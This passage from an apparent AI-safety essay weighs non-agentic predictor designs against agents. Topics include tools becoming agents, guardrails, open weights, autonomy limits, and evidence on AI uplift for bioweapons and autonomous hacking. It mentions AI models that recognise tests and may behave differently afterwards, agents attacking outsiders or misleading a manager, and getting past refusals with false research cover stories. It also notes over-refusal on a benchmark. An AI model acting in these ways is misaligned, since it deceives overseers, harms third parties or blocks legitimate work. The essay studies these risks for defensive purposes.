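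A loop around the Predictor would probably be weakest at coming up with actions to try. Choosing well from ten candidates is of little use if all ten are bad, and a programmer may have millions of possible edits to consider. The greenhouse task is easy because a person can list nearly everything worth trying. For harder tasks, a user could have an ordinary language model suggest actions and use the Predictor to choose between them. LawZero's planned guardrail has nearly the same structure, since it also scores actions that another AI system proposes, but it estimates the probability of harm instead of the probability of reaching the user's goal.

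Lack of practice might make the Predictor a clumsy agent at first, but that isn't a dependable safeguard. The clumsiness also gives users a reason to train the Predictor on the results of its actions. That training would break consequence invariance and could give the network goals of its own, and the safety case would then no longer apply.

### When the best plan is to build an agent

A tool might also recommend its own conversion. Stuart Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, argued this in a LessWrong post called *Tools want to become agents*. His argument runs as follows:

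1. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be far better than anything else they have.
3. The best plans make good use of the best resources.
4. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

The plan might create an agent without saying so plainly. Carrying it out might involve copying the tool's software into an agent, or might turn the tool into one as a side effect of something complicated. The plan might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, in which case they would be doing the scaffold's job.

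The LessWrong critic's worry about a cancer cure that involves building an AI agent is an example of this argument.

The title overstates the case, because a tool can rank a plan first without wanting anyone to carry it out. Armstrong also says the tool would be motivated to make people turn it into an agent, but that requires a preference about what they do with its answer, which a goalless Predictor doesn't have. The argument doesn't need this motive, since people may follow the recommendation anyway.

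One commenter on the post also objected that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. But Google Maps considers only routes, while a general planner might consider anything that helps achieve the user's goal. Another commenter suggested telling the tool to do a limited task and then stop. Armstrong replied that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent.

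Whether the agent plan ranks first depends on the criterion people give the tool. Suppose that a conventional research programme has a 20% chance of curing a certain cancer, and that giving the AI a laboratory and letting it act freely has a 35% chance. If the tool ranks plans only by the chance of a cure, the agent plan comes first. Now suppose that the agent plan also has a 5% chance of ending in loss of control, compared with 0.1% for the conventional programme, and that people consider this outcome ten times as bad as a cure is good. The conventional programme then comes first, with a score of 0.20 − 10 × 0.001 = 0.19, compared with 0.35 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.15 for the agent plan.

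An honest Predictor would give both risk estimates if someone asked for them. Armstrong's conclusion is therefore strongest when the question is narrow, and much weaker when it includes the downsides people care about. The conclusion also holds only if the agent is much better than a person working with the tool. Such an advantage is plausible in defending a network against an attack that lasts seconds, but less plausible in choosing which drug to test in a trial that takes years.

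The cancer example is harder to dismiss if the agent is hard to recognise. Readers would notice a step that said "build an autonomous AI", but they might not realise that an automated laboratory which chooses, runs and learns from its own experiments is also an autonomous AI. A guardrail could check whether any part of the plan would pursue a goal without human approval, but someone has to think to include that check.

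Armstrong told a sceptical commenter that he could easily construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but that the real question was how far such cases apply to the real world. Users might also turn a tool into an agent without the tool advising it. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop users from making a tool more agentic when each small step seems like a good idea. A company might first let the software run searches without asking, then let it make cheap purchases, and finally let it do everything without approval because staff have hardly ever refused a request.

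### Defences, and what public weights do to them

A company that runs the system on its own servers can limit how many queries each user makes. With 100 queries a day, the greenhouse program could make only ten decisions instead of 24. This defence is crude because it would also restrict a chemist who needs as many queries as the greenhouse program to get forecasts for 10,000 compounds. A limit also does little against someone who asks for a complete plan in one answer.

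The pattern of queries may be a better sign than their number that a user has turned the system into an agent. A company could look for accounts that keep asking about the same goal, each time with a longer log and a new list of actions. It could then ask what the program sending the queries is for, or require a person to approve the program's actions.

A guardrail can assess an agent's actions before the agent takes them. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said that such a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards. But ordering chemicals, booking a laboratory and hiring a courier could each pass if assessed separately, so the guardrail also needs the history of the task and a limit on the task's total risk. It also cannot check what the user's program does with an answer once that answer has left the company's servers.

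Both defences depend on the company keeping the network's weights (its parameters) private. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer see or limit the queries. Whoever runs the Predictor can also leave out the guardrail, because it is part of the scaffold, which they choose, and not of the Predictor itself.

Training the Predictor to refuse dangerous questions would violate consequence invariance, because it would reward refusals on the grounds that the answers would be harmful, and consequence invariance rules out rewards based on predicted effects as well as real ones. The design therefore keeps the Predictor honest, but it also means the Predictor will answer anyone who runs its weights without a guardrail.

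Publishing the weights would also let outside researchers search the Predictor for hidden goals and dangerous errors without trusting the company, and it would give any single company less control over a powerful system. But if the company later found a mistake, it could correct only the model on its own servers, not the copies people had already downloaded.

Keeping a model's weights closed helps only until they leak. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffold code leaked by accident in March 2026, and they argue that companies should protect scaffolds as well as weights. For user-built agents, protecting the weights matters more, because minimal scaffolds already work well and anyone can write one. Keeping one company's weights closed also achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally good predictor.

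Some checks would still work after a model is released publicly because they apply to the agent's actions. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment, and a laboratory can ask who placed an order, whichever model is behind the request. Bengio and colleagues concede that technical measures alone can't solve the problem, and also call for legislation, legal incentives and international treaties.

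## Why developers prefer agents, and proposals to hold them back

Laws and treaties against dangerous agents would have to overcome strong incentives to build them. A non-agentic design protects people only where developers use it, and many customers would rather buy a system that does the whole job than one that gives advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen expects agents to outcompete non-agentic systems because they get more done and because choosing their own actions makes them more intelligent.

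### The slowest step

The economic argument concerns the person who approves a tool's suggestions. Take a ten-hour task that consists of nine hours of work and one hour of review. If AI does the work s times faster and the review still takes an hour, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

10 / (1 + 9/s)

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. An AI system that works ten times as fast as a person cuts the task to 1.9 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. One that works 100 times as fast cuts it to 1.09 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. No system can speed the task up more than tenfold, because the hour of review remains.

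The incentive to drop the reviewer therefore grows as AI improves. Skipping the review saves one hour in ten when the AI works at human speed, but cuts the task from 65 minutes to about five when it works at 100 times that speed. Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading firm. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, faster software can never more than double the firm's trading speed, which would put it at a severe disadvantage against fully automated rivals.

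Amdahl's law limits how quickly one task can finish, but a company can still finish more tasks in a day by having ten reviewers check ten tasks at once. Many customers also don't mind waiting an hour for a report. Review can still be expensive, though. If the AI did its share for $10 and the reviewer charged $100, the review would make up 91% of the bill.

The reviewer may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

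Chess is an unusually favourable case for automation, though, because everyone agrees on what winning means and a lost game harms nobody. A reviewer is much more useful when people disagree about what a good result is, or when one error could be disastrous. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

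### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that agents will beat tools even at answering questions, because a system can benefit from choosing which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find a new material's melting point, which lies between 0 and 1,000 °C, to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about 1,000 tests. Testing at the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024.

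Acting can also produce data that nobody has collected. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof:

1. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can choose to do nothing except answer.
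2. Where other actions don't help, the agent does as well as the tool.
3. Where they do help, the agent can do better.
4. The best agent is therefore always at least as good as the best tool.

He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The second assumption raises a safety problem, because goals that extend into the future give an agent reason to protect itself. The proof also concerns only what an agent could do, and an agent that could answer as honestly as a goalless predictor might still have a reason not to.

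Most of Gwern's examples don't require agency in the sense of preferences about the world. A neural network that gives more weight to some words in a sentence chooses only within its own computation, and a program that always tests the midpoint follows a fixed rule. Scientist AI could use both methods, since Bengio and colleagues object only to choices that training rewards for their effects on the world.

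Experiments are a harder case because records alone are often not enough to tell cause from effect, as with the greenhouse heaters, so somebody has to intervene.

That somebody needn't be the AI system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed dividing the work as follows:

1. Scientist AI assigns probabilities to competing theories.
2. It suggests experiments that should reduce its uncertainty about them.
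3. A guardrail rejects dangerous or unethical experiments.
4. People run the remaining ones, or simulate them, and add the results to the data.

The second step uses information gain, the amount by which an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty. If two theories about why a crop is failing are equally likely, settling the question takes one bit of information. A soil test that comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other provides about 0.53 bits on average. A test that comes out positive 70% of the time under both provides none.

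Because the possible experiments are far too numerous to score one by one, Bengio and colleagues would have the system draw a theory at random according to its probability, simulate an experiment's outcome under that theory, and repeat this many times. One neural network would learn from these simulations to estimate an experiment's information gain, and a second would learn to propose experiments with high estimated gain.

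The system can learn from experiments it didn't run, but it has to wait for people to run them. If people need five minutes to approve and start each of 100 experiments, and each experiment depends on the last, they add more than eight hours. That delay is negligible for crop trials that last a season, but it extends a series of one-minute software tests from an hour and 40 minutes to ten hours. Much of the second argument therefore reduces to the first, and non-agentic systems would be least competitive in programming and AI research, where experiments are fast.

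### When learning to act makes predictions worse

There is some evidence that training a model to act makes it a worse predictor. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Models with feedback training predicted text consistently worse than those without it across nine collections, even on conversations with chatbots. The gap remained after Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection, which suggests that the lost ability wasn't just hidden by a new writing style.

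Li and colleagues think the cause is planning. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to be able to predict what it will write later, so it narrows its options. When they gave the models the same prompt 100 times, those trained with feedback kept returning to the same passages in the same order. Across 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence for each prompt appeared in an average of 60% of the answers.

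A predictor has to spread its probability over the plausible continuations, but a writer should pick one ending and build towards it. Suppose 60% of authors would give a story a happy ending and 40% a sad one. A predictor that gave the happy ending 99% would have an average logarithmic penalty of about 1.85, compared with 0.67 if it gave 60%.

Li and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a model of fixed size. Their experiments can't establish that, because they covered only a few models, now old, and one training method. Predicting what people write is also different from estimating what is true. But the results make the trivial proof a less reliable guide to practice, since an agent made from a predictor lost some of the predictor's ability.

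A company can avoid the trade-off by keeping both models. Li and colleagues themselves suggest using the predictor to simulate what might happen so that the agent can decide what to do. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a simple version for social situations that plans only one step ahead. The agent picks a possible action, a second model predicts how other people might interpret it and respond, and the agent revises the action before committing to it.

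An agent given a predictor won't necessarily use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that current agents fail to do so, focusing on when they consult the predictor and how they interpret its forecasts. If later agents learn to use predictors well, a good non-agentic predictor could be commercially valuable, but mainly as part of an agent.

### Agents and the alternative in late 2026

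Businesses had begun to adopt agents well before the latest models appeared. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with agents.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR measures them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original measurements, this horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

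The same models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. So for now, dropping the human reviewer from some jobs would lower the quality of the work.

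Time horizons may also overstate what agents can do in an ordinary office. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even so, AI developers seem to be getting a lot out of their own systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR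 discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if the estimate is even roughly right, a company that gave up its agents could fall behind quickly.

LawZero has far less money than the companies building agents. It had raised a little over US$35 million when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. Canada and Germany have promised up to C$300 million, several times as much.

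According to BetaKit, LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that market and government pressures can't compromise its safety work. It will now depend heavily on two governments, one of which presents the project as a way to strengthen Canada's own AI capacity.

LawZero doesn't plan to avoid agents altogether. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for building safer agents. They also thought people might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against dangerous ones, because treaties can't guarantee that nobody will build them.

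They would first use Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether such an agent can be made safe. Using an existing agent for this research would be risky, since it might propose code with a back door that nobody could detect. This plan makes the non-agentic stage temporary, so the plan's safety would depend on how carefully people decide when to end that stage.

### Where to draw the line

If agents are more profitable, voluntary restraint is unlikely to last. Bengio and colleagues describe the race as a game in which each player's pursuit of an advantage endangers everyone, and they see global coordination as the only solution. A common rule would also make an hour of human review much less of a handicap, because every competitor would have to spend it.

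The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes detailed rules to prevent the development of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Systems with only one or two of these properties would remain available as tools. Examples include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and an oracle, which is general but not autonomous.

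He would enforce the line in three main ways:

- Limits on computing power: governments would track large amounts of computing and cap it at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one.
- Liability: developers of systems that combine all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they hadn't been negligent.
- Graded safety rules: the requirements would become stricter as a system combined more of the three properties.

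The caps are probably the easiest part to check, because large data centres are hard to hide. But computing power doesn't measure agency, so a cap would stop a very large Predictor as well as a very large agent. It would do little to stop someone from turning a permitted predictor into an agent by putting it in a simple loop. More efficient algorithms would also let developers do more under the same cap.

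Liability discourages agents more directly. A company might earn an extra $1 million a year by using an agent instead of a tool, but with a 1% chance each year that the agent causes $200 million of damage. The company's expected loss is $2 million a year, so it should choose the tool. But if it owns only $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 million and the agent is still worth the risk to the company. Compulsory insurance could correct this for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

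Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, defined tool AI in a 2024 essay as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He wants countries to develop such tools as fast as they can, provided each product meets national safety standards, much as drugs must. He argues that the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it.

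This definition would permit an agent if its developer could show that people can control it. That would be difficult to show because some of the models in the 2026 incidents and follow-up tests identified their situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in an official trial might not continue after the product went on sale. Self-interest also gives a government little reason to support the policy if it believes its own developers can control what they build.

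Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face worry less about how intelligent a system is than about how much control people give up to it. Their 2025 paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* ranks systems by that loss of control. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use or decides whether a task needs another step. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code on its own, without limits set by people. Mitchell and her colleagues say nobody should build a system of this last kind.

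One example given of the value of human control is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing the different warning systems, which took longer than an automatic response would have.

Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on developers to enforce limits on autonomy. They ask developers to adopt clear levels of autonomy, build in reliable ways for people to take control, and verify that systems stay within their limits. These measures would be quicker to introduce than a treaty, but they would not constrain a developer who refuses to adopt them.

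Whether an agent uses code is also an imperfect test of whether it is acceptable. Programming agents already write and run code every day, so their acceptability depends on how reliably they are kept within their limits, and the agents that attacked outsiders in 2026 show that those limits can fail. Other agents can cause trouble without writing any code, as the greenhouse program did when it misled its manager using only an email account.

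A rule requiring human approval avoids some of these problems because it applies to what a system does, not how it works. It would be hard to enforce between rival countries, though. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't easily tell whether the person approving an agent's actions has checked them.

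## Misuse by people who can query the system

The person who approves an AI system's suggestions may intend harm. Suppose someone asks whether two common medicines are dangerous together. An honest answer protects a careful patient but also helps a poisoner, and the wording of the question may not reveal which of them is asking. A false answer might foil the poisoner, but it would put the patient at risk.

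Scientist AI's safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A system without goals has no motive to help or stop a poisoner.

### What answers add to an attack

An attack needs knowledge, planning, execution and persistence. An answering system can supply most of the first two.

| Part of an attack | What an answering system can supply | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, explanations and computer code | Good questions, and enough skill to notice a wrong answer |
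| Planning | An order of steps, estimates of what is likely to work, and advice when something fails | Accurate reports of what has happened so far |
| Execution | Nothing directly | Hands, materials and a laboratory, or somebody to enter commands |
| Persistence | Advice on recovering from setbacks | Weeks or months of work, money, secrecy and perhaps accomplices |

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that automated research systems make misuse a bigger problem because they can link searching the literature, designing experiments, choosing equipment and controlling laboratory machines. With an answering system, a person has to link these steps. That is a serious obstacle in biology, where execution takes weeks of delicate manual work, but a smaller one in hacking, where execution mostly happens on a computer.

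### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Uplift studies measure how much an AI system helps by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment chaired by Bengio, explains that these studies mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, because carrying out the dangerous tasks themselves could break the law or spread hazardous information.

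In 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 before releasing them. In the Claude 4 trial, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, saying that it had no definitive evidence of dangerous ability but couldn't rule it out. Earlier studies had mostly found small effects or none. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that previous uplift studies were tiny, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants, so one or two unusually able people could change the result.

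The largest public trial in a physical laboratory is much more informative. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that stand in for stages of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

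The main measure was whether someone finished all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did, so there was no sign of an advantage. At growing cells, one of the three tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

People with AI did tend to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and on 21 of them the AI group had the higher completion rate. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is fairly good evidence against a huge effect but not against a moderate one.

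How far the result applies to an accurate oracle depends on why the AI group failed. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. A more accurate system would make fewer of these mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe, and better answers would help less with those skills.

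The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But its models are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

On a computer, the help was much larger. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with several AI models got over 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

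On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

Novices with AI did no better than novices without it on one long virology task, in which both groups received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finding the paper would otherwise have been a large part of the work. The result is somewhat uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

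*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, a non-agentic design removes little of the biological risk, because an oracle can give the same help by answering questions, and a person has to do the laboratory work either way. The design would matter more if attackers could use automated laboratories.

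According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a newer trial used a different comparison group. The developer, Reflection, compared novices who used its Beam model with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model. Both groups wrote plans and did no laboratory work, and the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. Such a trial measures only the difference between the two models, so it could find no extra risk even if both helped a great deal.

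### Experts and design models

There is less evidence about experts. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. That suggests the model could help even a specialist, but the study did not measure how well specialists perform when they use it.

The biggest gain may go to people between novices and experts, such as scientists from a neighbouring field. They already have laboratory skills and can recognise a bad suggestion, so they mostly lack knowledge, which an answering system supplies. The review of AI and biosecurity also predicts that such scientists will use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. The *International AI Safety Report* treats as unresolved whether AI mainly helps novices or existing experts.

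Experts can also use biological design models, which learn from biological data and propose new molecules, proteins or whole genomes. These models are about as far from agents as an AI system can be, since they take a specification and return a design. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. The tool could serve either purpose, so its safety depended on what the user asked for.

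More recently, researchers used such a model to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. Designs often fail, and somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. But users can now have AI agents operate these tools through ordinary conversation, which makes the tools easier for less skilled people to use.

One survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. The *International AI Safety Report* cites another study that judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of all the highest-performing tools.

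Some developers leave data about dangerous pathogens out of training. Doing this for Scientist AI would also weaken its guardrail, which relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. A Predictor that knew little about pathogens would be worse at detecting dangerous questions about them.

### Hacking with and without an agent

An AI agent can carry out an entire attack on a computer network. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network, Zero Energy, is the institute's hardest test so far and has no deliberately planted way in. In April, the institute had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a much weaker network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

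Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that real companies would be harder to attack, because the test had no security team watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

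Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. An equally capable oracle could suggest the same hypotheses and write the same tools, but a person would have to run the experiments and tools and report the results back to it.

A rough calculation shows how much that would slow the attacker. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 commands, and a person needs a minute to enter each one and copy the result back to the oracle (both numbers are invented). That adds about 33 hours to the median run of 15.4 hours, so the attack takes roughly three times as long. The delay would be only a nuisance to someone attacking a single valuable target.

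A hundred copies of the agent could attack 100 networks in a day or so for about $16,800. One person entering commands for 33 hours per network would need more than a year and a half of full-time work, and defenders could use that time to notice the method and fix the weakness. The attacker could hire helpers, but they need paying, make mistakes and may talk to the police.

Removing autonomy therefore helps most against low-effort attacks on many targets at once. It helps least against a government or well-staffed criminal group with a single target, which may be the more likely source of a catastrophe. Even the protection against mass attacks lasts only until somebody writes a short program to query the system in place of a person, which is another case of a user-built agent.

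Tests suggest that complete attacks are still harder for models than single hacking tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained hacking challenges at least once. On scenarios that also required planning, adapting and recovering from failures, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since solving a challenge once is easier than solving it reliably. An oracle's user would have to make up for much of the model's weakness in complete attacks, and a novice might do worse than the model.

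In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September 2026. The agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Their advantage over human attackers was that they were faster and cheaper, searched more thoroughly, and learned immediately from failure. An oracle would offer much less of this advantage. The agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones may not be.

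The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, is already dated on autonomous cyberattacks. It said that AI systems couldn't yet carry them out and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The closest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. The report attributed this limit to the models' unreliability over long sequences of steps, which was a much smaller problem by December.

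### Refusals, guardrails and vetted access

Companies usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. These measures have improved, but researchers have got past them by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

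Refusals can also block useful work. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of digital biology tasks for AI agents, some models refused so often that their scores are unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter an attacker better than a refusal, because an attacker who is refused knows to try another way. Scientist AI couldn't use this defence without giving up the honesty its safety case depends on. The tactic would be risky for any system, since a doctor mistaken for an attacker would also get the wrong answer.

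Scientist AI would rely on its guardrail, which could be harder to fool with a false cover story than today's models are. Through contextualization, the system would treat a user's claim to be a vaccine researcher as something the user said rather than as a fact. The claim should hardly change the estimated risk, since an attacker would say the same thing.

The guardrail still needs a suitable definition of harm. Suppose 100,000 people ask the same question and one of them is planning an attack. The answer would raise that person's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and nobody can tell who it is. The guardrail could then behave in two very different ways:

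- If the harm is "this user carries out an attack", the answer triples the estimated chance for every user, from 1 in 10 million to 3 in 10 million. The guardrail compares relative changes, so with a strict threshold it refuses all 100,000 people.
- If the harm is "anyone carries out an attack", a single answer raises the chance only from 1% to 1.00002%. The guardrail releases it every time, and after 100,000 answers the chance has reached 3%.

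Neither result is satisfactory, and a better Predictor wouldn't help much if the question contains no clue about who is asking. A total risk budget would prevent the gradual increase, but it would also cut off legitimate users once the budget ran out.

Vetted access deals with the problem more directly by checking who the users are. Some developers already restrict certain cybersecurity and biology products to approved organisations, and Google DeepMind limits its protein-design system AlphaProteo to selected researchers. With vetting, a vaccine laboratory could get detailed answers that an anonymous user couldn't. This disadvantages honest people who have no institution behind them, and the check fails if an approved user is malicious or loses control of an account.

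Vetting also works only while the best models are closed. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, attackers could have an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

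Checks on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would still work with open models. They are especially valuable against misuse of a system that only answers questions, because they apply when the attacker carries out the plan, which is the stage where the system helps least.

### Why accuracy helps both sides

Defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Someone protecting a network has to find its weaknesses, and a laboratory developing a treatment may need to know how a pathogen causes disease. The AI Security Institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A non-agentic design would leave out the autonomy, but an oracle that is good at programming would still be able to explain a lot about breaking into computers.

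AI has already helped defenders a great deal. In November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. He also warned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

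For now, attackers probably benefit more from AI than defenders do. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose AI makes a mistake can usually try again, whereas a hospital's AI might shut down the hospital's own equipment by mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

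A more trustworthy system might therefore help network defenders more than attackers, because a lack of trust is holding the defenders back. In biology, it could help attackers more. Novices in the laboratory trial received wrong advice that they may have been unable to recognise, and a reliable system would remove that problem. Defence is also slower in biology, since a new vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing, while a software company can send out a patch within days.

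A developer can help defenders by giving them access to the system first. Even a lead of four to seven months would let software companies find and fix many weaknesses before attackers had a comparable open model. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and that gives considerable power to whoever runs the system.

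## Seizure of power by those who run the system

Vetting, query limits and filters do not restrain the person who controls them. A chief executive can approve her own account, lift her query limit and have the filter switched off. *AI Integrity* (2026) observes that executives at AI companies face weaker constraints than ordinary insiders, because they can often override security controls and find a reason for unusual access.

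Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned in 2014 that an oracle that works exactly as intended could give the operator asking the questions a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. An earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), deals mainly with controlling the machine. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

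*Superintelligence 15*, which summarises the chapter, notes that this risk makes it less obvious that an oracle is safer than a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own. People might design a sovereign to serve everyone, whereas an oracle serves whoever is allowed to ask.

### What sole access is worth

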